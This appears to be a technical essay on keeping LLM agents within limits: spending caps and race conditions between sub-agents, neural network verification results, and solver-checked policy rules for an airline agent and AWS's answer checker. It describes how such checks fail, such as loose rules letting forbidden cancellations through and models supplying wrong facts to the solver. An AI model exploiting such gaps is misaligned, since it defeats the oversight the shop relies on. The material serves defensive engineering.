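Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects and found 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026. One user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that compacts the conversation history. The largest loss a single user reported was about $2,150.

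The catalogue also contains 47 entries that are not confirmed overruns, such as requests to add a missing spending limit. The most common cause across all 110 entries was an agent that kept retrying a failed step (27 entries). In 12 entries the project had no working budget limit, and in 11 the problem arose when an agent delegated work to several others.

These numbers don't show how common overruns are. Khan considered only popular projects that had a budget setting or an existing report of overspending, then searched them for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", so the sample was bound to contain overruns. It also leaves out commercial products with private issue trackers, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular projects without filtering for budget problems and found relevant reports in 12. This suggests that the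 problem extends beyond the original sample, but it doesn't give a rate per agent or per run.

### Counting dollars before the call

Khan compared several ways to keep an agent within a cap on what it spends on model calls. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as the library, with none of 30 runs going over the cap. Both estimated the cost of the next call and refused it if it might push spending over the cap, much as the refund gate does.

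Five other set-ups exceeded a cap of two cents in all 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps the agent could take, which doesn't limit the cost of a step. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, a limit of five iterations let an agent spend almost 14 times the cap. The other two set-ups counted dollars but checked the total only after each call, when the money was already spent.

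The same problem appears in *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), where an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. When Khan used Ye and Tan's software to check the estimated cost before each call, spending stayed within the cap.

### Two refunds on one reading

A counter that is correct for one agent can fail when several agents share it. Suppose two sub-agents, A and B, issue refunds from the same $500 budget. The shop has already paid $450, and each sub-agent wants to refund $50. The steps can happen in this order:

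1. A reads the total, 450.
2. B reads the total, 450.
3. A tests 450 + 50 ≤ 500 and gets permission to pay.
4. B tests 450 + 50 ≤ 500 and gets permission to pay.
5. A pays $50, which brings the total to $500.
6. B pays $50, which brings the total to $550.

Both tests were correct for the number they used. The error may not even show in the stored total. If B calculates the new total from its old reading, it records $450 + $50 = $500, although the shop has paid $550.

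The proof for the refund gate used the letter s both for the total that the gate tests and for the total to which it adds the refund. It therefore assumed that these were the same number. Writing v for the total that the sub-agent read, the verification condition should have been:

for every s, v and r, if s ≤ 500, 0 < r ≤ 100 and v + r ≤ 500, then s + r ≤ 500.

This is false for v = 450, s = 500 and r = 50, which are B's values at step 6. All the constraints are linear, so a solver would find a counterexample immediately, but it is harder to notice that the program has two totals.

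Adding v = s to the assumptions makes the condition true again. A lock can guarantee that v = s by making B wait until A has read the total, tested it, paid and recorded the payment.

This kind of error is called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that an outdated reading does not always make an action wrong. If B had read 400 and the total had since risen to 450, its $50 refund would still fit within the limit. A gate that refused every refund based on an old reading would block this one, but one that repeated the test at the moment of payment would allow it.

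Holding a lock becomes impractical when a payment has to wait for a slow model or a human's approval. The gate can instead reserve the money. Let h be the total of all refunds that the gate has approved but not yet paid. The gate approves a new refund only if

s + h + r ≤ 500,

and then adds r to h. When the shop pays the refund, r moves from h to s. The invariant is s + h ≤ 500. The test ensures that an approval preserves it, and a payment leaves the sum unchanged. Since h is never negative, s can't exceed 500.

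In the example, A's approval raises h to 50, so B's test becomes 450 + 50 + 50 ≤ 500 and fails. The proof works for any number of sub-agents, provided the gate tests the budget and updates h without handling another request in between. The payment protocol in *AESP* (2026) checks and reserves money in a single step for this reason.

### What the race did in experiments

Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that each made one model call. The table gives amounts in thousandths of a cent. A call cost 23 and the estimate was 31, except in the last row, where a shorter prompt reduced the actual cost to 1.

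| Version | Cap | Calls allowed | Amount spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust library, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust library, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

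Without a lock, all three sub-agents passed the test before any of them recorded a cost. The third version stayed within the cap only because it refused every call, since each share of 20 was smaller than the estimate of 31.

The model settings made the runs almost identical, so the "30 of 30" result shows how the failure happens but not how often it would happen in real use. The unlocked counter also stayed within any cap of 69 or more, so a programmer who tested it with a cap that high would see nothing wrong.

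*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. In a test with 256 simultaneous transfers and a budget with room for 50, an unprotected check let about 80 through. Checking the limit with Cedar, AWS's policy language, made no difference when the application looked up the total first and passed it to Cedar with the request. Every version with locks or reservations allowed exactly 50.

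Peng and Wu also tested transfers that had to wait for a person's approval. Checking the budget again after approval prevented overspending, but competing transfers had already used the money, so all the approved transfers failed. When the system reserved the money first, all the approved transfers went through.

### Budgets that a program cannot copy

A shop could also avoid sharing a counter by giving each sub-agent its own part of the budget, with the parts adding up to no more than the whole. According to the documentation of Docker's agent software, if every sub-agent got a full allowance, a run could multiply its spending limit by starting more sub-agents. The drawback of splitting is that if A has $30 left and B has $40, neither can pay a $60 refund, although the shop still has $70.

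Khan's library uses the programming language Rust to prevent sub-agents from spending the same money twice. In most languages, a program can copy a number freely, which is how A and B both came to act on the same $50. In Rust, a value can have a single owner. Passing the value to another part of the program moves it there, and the compiler rejects any later use of it under the old name.

The library represents the money left in a budget as a value of this kind and provides no way to copy it. Spending uses up the old budget and returns a new one with the remainder. Splitting uses up the old budget and returns two smaller ones.

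Suppose a Rust program holds a $50 budget and passes it to sub-agent A. If a later line passes the same budget to sub-agent B, the program fails to compile with the error "use of moved value". The programmer has to split the budget or wait for A to return what is left. The compiler rejected all three ways Khan wrote the race: giving both sub-agents the same budget, copying it, and using the original after splitting it.

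The compiler's guarantee covers every run of the program. To establish it, the compiler only tracks which part of the program owns each budget and does no arithmetic on the amounts. The program enforces the cap with ordinary subtraction as it runs.

The guarantee applies only to code that uses the library properly. A programmer can still keep the total in an ordinary shared number and introduce the same race, or create a second budget without authorisation. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, and a Python programmer who uses a lock correctly gets the same protection. The Rust library's advantage is that a programmer who forgets to coordinate the sub-agents gets an error before the program runs instead of an overspend afterwards.

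Neither the library nor an ordinary lock coordinates programs on different computers. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a budget can then be overspent even when the initial split is correct. Suppose the shop has paid $450, and A reserves the last $50 and sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a while the gate assumes the payment failed and releases the $50, which B then spends. If A's payment goes through after all, the shop has paid $550.

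The invariant s + h ≤ 500 held for the recorded numbers throughout, but s no longer included every payment. To fix this, Zhu and Wang keep the money reserved until the payment service confirms whether the payment happened. This keeps spending within the budget, but if no confirmation ever comes, the reserved money can never be used.

### Paying for a call of unknown cost

The shop knows the amount of a refund before it pays, but not the cost of a model call, because that depends on how much the model writes. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 coding problems, four times each. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. The models also predicted their own use poorly: the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and all the models underestimated. *TokenCast* (2026) updates its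 forecast as the agent works, which can help with planning. But a forecast can be too low, so a guaranteed cap needs an upper bound on the cost.

Let e be the amount reserved for a call, c its actual cost, s the amount already spent and B the budget. The proof is again one line:

if s + e ≤ B and c ≤ e, then s + c ≤ B.

The only difficult part is ensuring c ≤ e. Khan's library estimates the cost of the input from its length in bytes and the cost of the output from the maximum length the caller allows. For Anthropic's models it doubles the estimate, because in one test the actual count reached 1.88 times the basic estimate.

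By default, the library reserved four to six times the actual cost. In Khan's example, a company with 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 would set aside $3,000 to cover $500 of spending. The library releases the excess after each call, but a large reservation can block a call that would have fitted within the budget. In a trial with a cap of five cents, it completed 22 of 40 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18, although the remaining money would have paid for about five more at the average cost per task. In Ray's terms, the gate was sound but not transparent. Using the provider's token counter reduced reservations to between 1 and 1.1 times the actual cost, but added one to two seconds to each call.

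Reasoning models make the estimate harder because they generate text to work through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, users pay for this text as output but can't see it through the programming interface. Khan reports that the hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and excludes these models from the guarantee because the limit on output length doesn't cover hidden reasoning.

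This exclusion seems broader than necessary under the providers' current rules. In Anthropic's *adaptive thinking*, the output limit is a hard cap on reasoning and visible text combined. *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes the same rule for OpenAI's models. A separate "thinking budget" is less reliable, since Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes it as a target rather than a strict cap. A gate can still bound the cost of a call by reserving enough for the full output limit. But most calls use far less than the limit, and Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost with reasoning models.

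The counter also depends on the provider to report what each call used. Khan cites four reports from one project in which these figures were missing or wrong, and simulated the consequences. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, and the average excess was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. The counter can't detect this, because the reported costs always fit within the budget. In the second case, comparing the counter with the actual bill after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over the cap to 593 and the average excess to about 23%.

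That correction works only if the bill is accurate. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could overstate the number of hidden tokens or pad the reasoning with useless text. It calls for audits because customers can't check text they never see.

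## When the threshold sits inside a trained model

The proofs about gates hold whatever the language model proposes, because ordinary code makes the decision. But that code can depend on a number that a trained model computes. Suppose the shop trains a small neural network to score refund claims. The gate approves a claim automatically if its score is at least 5 and otherwise sends it to a person.

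The comparison with 5 is one line of code, but the score comes from the network's weights, which a training program adjusted. Reading the code therefore no longer shows which claims the gate will approve. The $500 budget is still safe, because its proof doesn't depend on why the gate allows a refund.

### Two units and four cases

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get a number x, and then applies a simple function to x. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs y = max(0, x). The weights no longer change after training, so x is a linear expression. The ReLU itself is a choice between two linear cases:

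either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0.

Let a be the number of orders a customer has placed and b the age of the account in months. A network with two ReLU units computes

score = max(0, a − 3) + max(0, b − 2).

The shop treats an account as new if a ≤ 5 and b ≤ 4, and wants no new account to get an automatic refund. Each unit has two cases, which gives four combinations:

| Orders | Age of account | Score | Highest score for a new account |
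|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 3 | b ≤ 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a ≥ 3 | b ≤ 2 | a − 3 | 2 |
| a ≤ 3 | b ≥ 2 | b − 2 | 2 |
| a ≥ 3 | b ≥ 2 | a + b − 5 | 4 |

None reaches 5, so the property holds.

To find a violation, a verifier looks for values of a and b, and of the two units' outputs, that satisfy linear constraints joined by "and" and "or". This is the existential fragment again, but over the real numbers, because networks usually work with fractions. Each row of the table is a linear programming problem, which is easy to solve on its own. The full search is difficult because n units can give up to 2ⁿ rows.

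Katz, Barrett and colleagues stated in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete. A proof followed in 2021, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026). The problem is in NP because a list of which case each unit is in is short evidence of a violation, and linear programming can check whether any input fits that list.

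Checking a threshold inside a trained network is as hard as any problem in NP because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let the inputs x, y and z each be 0 or 1, for false or true. The unit max(0, z − x − y) outputs 1 if the clause "x or y or not z" is false, and 0 otherwise. With one unit per clause, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all the units output 0. Further units can rule out fractional inputs. For example, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

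### Bounds first, then splits

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues then proved properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

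Three hundred units with two cases each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method to avoid checking most of them. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, and only occasionally has to split a unit into its two cases.

Today's best verifiers start by calculating bounds. Consider another network, with a single input a between 0 and 5:

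score = max(0, a − 3) + max(0, 4 − a).

The first unit outputs at most 2 and the second at most 4, so the score is at most 6, which doesn't prove that it stays below 5. The bound is too high because the units reach their maximums at different inputs, the first at a = 5 and the second at a = 0.

Splitting the first unit into its cases solves this. If a ≤ 3, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 4. If a ≥ 3, the first unit outputs at most 2 and the second at most 1, so the total is at most 3.

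A verifier can also avoid the split by using bounds that depend on a. When a is between 0 and 5, the first unit never exceeds 0.4a and the second never exceeds 4 − 0.8a. The sum of these bounds is 4 − 0.4a, which is at most 4. In larger networks such bounds are often still too loose, so the verifier splits units or input ranges and calculates new bounds for each part. Graphics processors can calculate the bounds for many parts at once.

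The verifier doesn't need separate cases for units whose input can't change sign within the permitted range, so a large network can be easier to verify than a small one.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the 24 groups of problems. Parameters are a network's weights and constants.

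| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Problems | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, mostly with weights of 1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 480 seconds | 45 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 160 |
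| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 |

The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within the limit. Splitting appears to matter a great deal, because a deliberately simple entry that calculates bounds but never splits proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

For the image classifiers, the property is usually that small changes to an image's pixels don't change its label. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so those results are less impressive than the network's size suggests.

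The vision transformer and CIFAR-100 results are lower partly because the organisers of those groups removed problems that a basic method could solve. A less selective test used all 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be robust and easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN left about 5% of the 60,000 problems undecided. But an attempt can finish without proving the label stable. The most accurate of these networks labelled 85% of the images correctly, but the verifier could prove the label both correct and stable for only 60%.

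The competition also tested whether the verifiers gave correct answers. One group of problems translated 100 logic puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks, so the organisers knew the answers in advance. Four tools solved them all. Tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and gained 10 for a right one. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, one for the winner, and none for Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems decided. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months using Claude Code.

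### A verified filter for sentences

The sentence classifiers are the closest of these networks to something an agent might use. They come from the safeNLP benchmark, which covers recognising when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot and recognising medical questions that a chatbot could answer harmfully. Its designers suggest that verified classifiers could screen messages before a larger model receives them.

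A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLU units classifies the list. To state a property, the designers reworded a sentence in many ways, converted every version into numbers and took the smallest box containing them all. The verifier had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box that might not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only points inside the box, and a customer can word the question in a way that produces a point outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers, which is by far the larger of the two models.

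### Networks that round

A proof about real numbers doesn't automatically apply to a computer, which rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic with rounding down, evaluating this from left to right gives 0, but subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1. Computers that run many additions in parallel can change the order from one run to the next.

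The new-account property has some protection against this, because the score is at most 4 and the threshold is 5. Ordinary rounding errors in such a small network are far too small to close that gap. However, a margin doesn't protect against sabotage. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the additions and change their behaviour in response. None of the verifiers they tested gave correct bounds on the outputs when these networks ran in the environment that triggered the change.

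VNN-COMP 2026 dealt with rounding by checking all counterexamples with the same software. A counterexample that works only if the output may be off by 0.0001 earns points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using the same software makes borderline results reproducible but does not settle what happens on other computers.

A verifier could instead analyse the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests this by translating networks into C code for general software verifiers. It concludes that the approach works in principle but existing tools can't yet handle problems this large.

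Quantised networks use numbers with few digits, such as 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. This brings back the difficulties with whole numbers that linear programming avoids. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) reported that verifiers could handle only much smaller networks when they were quantised, and proved the problem PSPACE-hard when properties can refer to individual bits. Alsmann and colleagues attributed the extra difficulty to those properties rather than to the rounding, and proved that verifying quantised networks is still NP-complete for linear properties.

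The same classification can cover cases that differ greatly in practice. The traffic sign networks are an extreme case of quantisation, since most of their weights are 1 or −1. In 2026, no tool proved any property of them. The winner decided 36 problems, all by finding counterexamples.

### The distance to a language model

The language model in the airline trials described at the start had 26 billion parameters, nearly 190 times as many as VGGNet16, and it is far from the largest in use. Memory is one obstacle to verifying networks of this size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard verifiers have to fit the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single processor. Their approach adapts methods used to train large models to spread this data over several processors.

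More memory would not tighten the bounds, and the structure of language models makes tight bounds harder to get. Language models are transformers, whose attention layers determine how much each word influences the others. These layers multiply numbers computed from one word by numbers computed from another. Both factors depend on the input, so this is a product of two variables, and splitting it into a few cases doesn't make it linear. The layers then apply softmax, a function that uses exponentials.

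Verifiers replace such products with linear bounds. If q is between 1 and 3 and k is between 2 and 4, then

qk ≤ 4q + k − 4 and qk ≤ 2q + 3k − 6.

At q = 3 and k = 2, the product is 6. The first bound gives 10 and the second gives exactly 6. At q = 1 and k = 4, the product is 4, and the first bound is exact while the second gives 8. An established method always uses the first kind of bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses both. It writes the smaller of two bounds A and B as A − max(0, A − B), which contains a ReLU, so it can use existing methods for ReLU networks.

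This reduced the number of false alarms in most of their tests on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compact language model. Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage". The competition's results on vision transformers support this view. These models have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make verification possible, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result is hard to assess because the designers had removed the problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly accepted everything would have got the same score.

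A verifier, however good, also needs a formula to prove. "The label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1/255" is easy to write as linear constraints, but nobody has a comparable formula for "the agent never misleads a customer".

### Asking the model in every situation

If an agent can face only a limited number of situations, a verifier can ignore the weights and query the model for its action in each one. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this with five models of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*.

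The program starts from a mathematical description of a small environment. It describes the initial state in a prompt, gets an action from the model and works out which states can follow. It repeats this for every new state. Once no new states appear, a program called Storm calculates the exact probability of a bad outcome.

In one environment, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In another, a player crosses an icy 4-by-4 grid with holes and often slips sideways. In the third, a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the total time in seconds, with the number of states in brackets.

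| Model | Taxi | Icy grid | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 34 (6) | 15,276 (17) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 (11) | 13 (17) | 678 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 7 (11) | 3 (17) | 10 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21 (11) | 14 (17) | 133 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 5 (11) | 0.5 (4) | 8 (48) |

Gross and colleagues found that most of the time was spent waiting for the language model's answers. For comparison, a small network trained specifically for the taxi task took 5 seconds for 252 states. Although DeepSeek-R1 was the smallest model tested on the grid, it was by far the slowest, probably because it writes out its reasoning before each answer.

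The method gives exact results, and many of them showed that the models performed badly. Three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel, and four had at least a 96% chance of falling into a hole on the grid. Mistral never fell in, but only because it could reach just four squares, so it couldn't reach the goal either, which is six moves from the start.

These results hold for one wording of the prompt and one fixed random seed, which makes the model give the same answer each time. They also require a model without memory, whose decision depends only on the current state. A refund agent would qualify if it knew only the amount spent, s, and the number of refunds made, n. The correct gate allows 2,973 combinations of s and n. Checking them all would take about 50 minutes at roughly one second per answer, the rate for Llama in the trader environment.

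A real refund agent also reads what the customer writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token messages, and the model might respond differently to any of them.

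## Whether the formula says what the policy means

The proof for the refund gate shows that the agent never pays out more than $500, but not that this is the limit the shop wanted. As Acar and Goldweber (2026) write in *Safe Autoformalization*, "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence". If the shop's written policy is "refunds must not exceed $500", it could mean that no single refund may exceed $500, that no customer may receive more than $500, or that the agent may not pay out more than $500 in total. A solver can quickly check whether a gate enforces any one of these limits, but it can't determine which one the shop meant.

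The facts can be wrong as well as the rule. If a gate applies the right formula to the wrong booking date, the solver's answer will be correct for that date but may be wrong for the actual booking.

### Four attempts to formalise an airline's rules

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates the 1,242-word policy of a simulated airline help desk into formulas. The agent has 13 tools and 50 tasks. Before each tool call, a checker collects the relevant facts, adds the assumption that the policy permits the call, and uses Z3 to check whether these are consistent with the rules. If Z3 returns "sat", the call goes through. If it returns "unsat", the checker blocks the call and sends the agent the conflicting statements, and the agent can revise its plan up to three times.

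They tried four ways of producing the formulas:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A language model writes the formulas directly | Syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules |
| The model also gets Z3's error messages and repairs its formulas | 50–60 lines with correct syntax, but many essential rules missing |
| Amazon's automated reasoning tool translates the policy | About 600 lines, but many rules too loose |
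| Amazon's tool gets extra instructions, and people correct the result | The version used in the experiment |

A language model judged that the third version covered about 95% of the policy. But a translation can cover a rule without enforcing it, as the clause on cancellations shows.

### A rule that blocks nothing

As in Soteria's example, customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking, and h is the number of hours since then. Write c for "the agent may cancel". Amazon's tool translated the clause as an implication:

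if h ≤ 24, then c.

This looks like a faithful translation. Now suppose a customer asks to cancel after 30 hours. The checker asks Z3 whether three statements can be true together:

h = 30, c is true, and if h ≤ 24, then c.

The rule has no effect when h is more than 24, so Z3 returns "sat" and the agent cancels the booking. This rule can never block a cancellation, because the implication is true whenever c is true.

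The repair is to add the missing half:

c is true if and only if h ≤ 24.

At 30 hours, c can be true only if 30 ≤ 24, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the checker blocks the call.

Winston and colleagues explain that written policies often leave such prohibitions implicit. A person who reads that customers may cancel within 24 hours understands that they may not cancel later. Writing "if and only if" makes the prohibition explicit, but the writer must first find every exception. If a later page lets insured customers cancel at any time, the repaired rule would wrongly prevent them from cancelling after 24 hours. The correct version is "c is true if and only if h ≤ 24 or the customer has insurance".

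The checker could instead test whether the rules prove that a call is permitted, rather than whether permission is consistent with them. To do this, it would check whether c could be false. At 10 hours, the original rule forces c to be true, so the call goes through. At 30 hours, c could be false, so the checker blocks the call. The incomplete rule works under this test, and forgetting an exception blocks a legitimate call instead of letting a forbidden one through.

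In AWS's policy language Cedar, the gate blocks every call that no "permit" rule matches, and a "forbid" rule overrides any permission (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026, *Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS article for start-ups). A Cedar rule that permits cancellation when h ≤ 24 therefore doesn't need a second rule forbidding it when h > 24, unless another rule would permit it then.

The program in *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) sends a question to a reviewer, who can be a person or a language model, when a policy lists the ways to get permission for an action but doesn't state whether the list is complete. From the reviewed answers, it calculates which requests the final policy must allow and which it must refuse, and a solver checks each draft against both. If the reviewer confirms that cancellation is allowed only within 24 hours, a draft that allows it at 30 hours fails,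 and the solver returns the 30-hour request as a counterexample.

In a test with 200 written requirements, this process produced a policy that allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote the policies directly. In three of the 22 failures, the process produced no policy. In the other 19, the policy passed every check, so the reviewed targets must have been wrong or too loose.

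### What the checker changed

With the checker, the share of the airline agent's write calls (calls that change data) that were invalid fell from about half to 29%. The agent also made slightly fewer correct write calls, so the checker's protection also meant losing some useful work.

With the checker, the agent's overall success rate was only slightly higher, but its success was more consistent across repeated attempts. Winston and colleagues ran each task four times and estimated how often the agent would succeed once, twice in a row, and so on up to four times. From one attempt to four in a row, the success rate fell by 26% with the checker and by 40% without it.

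Some of the remaining invalid calls may have got through because rules were still too loose, and others may have broken no rule but been wrong for the task, such as a booking on the wrong flight. The study doesn't separate these causes. The result may also be somewhat too favorable, because the researchers found some of the loose rules by running the benchmark and then repaired them. New tasks could expose others.

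Wrong facts are another possible cause. GPT-4o read the conversation and the proposed call and supplied the values that Z3 checked. If a customer writes "I booked this morning" and the model enters h = 6 for a booking that is 30 hours old, even the repaired rule allows the cancellation. The solver can't detect this error, just as a budget counter can't detect that a provider has under-reported the cost of a call.

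A gate can avoid the problem when a reliable record exists, for example by taking the booking time from the airline's database. Other facts exist only in the conversation, such as whether the customer has clearly agreed to a change, which may depend on how someone interprets a reply like "fine, I suppose".

### Amazon's checks on a chatbot's answers

The tool in the third and fourth attempts is part of Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, a commercial service from AWS. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. ARc checks what a chatbot tells customers, not which tools an agent calls. It first turns a policy document into rules, which people can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise and a conclusion. By default, ARc continues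 only if a solver finds that all three translations mean the same thing.

ARc approves an answer as "valid" only if the conclusion follows from the rules and the premise. Given the loose cancellation rule and the answer "you can still cancel after 30 hours", it would return "satisfiable", which means the rules neither prove nor contradict the answer.

One of their examples shows why a solver is useful once the translation is right. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax brings the total to $35.75. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough. Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, judged the answer correct. But visitors can also buy $1 credits for 60 cents each, in packs of five. Using credits reduces the discount to 25%, but 15 credits still bring the total down to about $35.34. The solver returned this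 combination as a counterexample.

An and colleagues tested ARc three times on each of 563 questions with answers, using rules that nobody had corrected. In 10 of the 1,689 decisions, ARc approved an invalid answer. An and colleagues report this as 99.4% "soundness", but a system that approved nothing would score 100% on that measure. Of ARc's 179 approvals, 5.6% were wrong, and it approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. Buliani and colleagues write that more than 99% of the approvals were correct, but the figure in An and colleagues' paper is 94.4%.

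When ARc required three translations to agree instead of relying on one, its wrong approvals fell from 27 to 10, but its right approvals also fell, from 317 to 169. A panel of language models that judged the answers without formulas, and had to be unanimous, made 30 wrong approvals and 366 right ones.

Correcting the rules by hand improved ARc's results in a small test on Ryanair's refund policy. Before the corrections, ARc approved 11 of the 44 valid answers and 2 of the 18 that were not valid. Afterwards it approved 20 of the valid answers and none of the others. The corrections took several person-hours. The people who made them had already seen about two-thirds of the test questions, so the improvement on unseen questions could be smaller.

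One of the problems they fixed was a clash between two rules. Near the start, the policy denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it grants refunds in special cases, such as when the airline denied the passenger boarding. The automatic translation missed that the second rule was an exception to the first, so for a passenger who was denied boarding, the translated rules implied both that a refund was due and that it wasn't.

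Such a clash is dangerous for a tool that only checks what follows from the rules, because every conclusion follows from a contradiction. ARc therefore first tests whether the premise contradicts the rules. Here it returned "impossible" and identified the two rules, so a person could add the exception.

Other problems were in the policy itself. It says that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but does not say whether this includes passengers who waited and then flew. A translator can choose either reading, but only the airline can decide which is right.

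### Errors in both directions

The wider evidence on translation shows a similar gap between correct syntax and correct meaning. A survey by Dantas and colleagues reports that language models write formulas with valid syntax more than 90% of the time. On one benchmark for translating planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

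The survey rates the certainty of these last two figures as "Very Low" because they come from a single benchmark in a narrow domain. GPT-4o is also an old model now. In the direct-writing test of Vatsa and colleagues, the much newer GPT-6-Luna wrote 132 correct policies out of 200. The tasks are too different to measure progress, but about a third of the newer model's policies were still wrong. Dantas and colleagues conclude that the main limit on verification is getting the specification right, not the power of the verifier. A verifier with a wrong formula can report that an unsafe plan has no violations, which is worse than no report if people rely on it.

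Rules can also be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to turn an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar rules. An earlier team had hand-coded 23 of the 88. The new rules covered more of the policy, but they blocked 85 of 86 recorded runs in which an agent doing ordinary work tried to change a record. None of those runs violated the hand-coded rules.

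Mondl and colleagues attribute the extra blocks to the wider coverage. That may be right, since many of the blocked calls lacked a required confirmation. But rules that were much too strict would also block more calls, and the experiment didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job. Cedar's tools checked the generated rules for syntax errors and contradictions, but only another language model checked their meaning.

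If some error is unavoidable, a budget gate should err on the strict side. Acar and Goldweber propose doing this by combining a solver with a language model. In the case of "refunds must not exceed $500", a limit on the grand total implies a limit on each customer's total, which implies a limit on each refund. A solver can prove these implications and rank the three readings from strictest to loosest.

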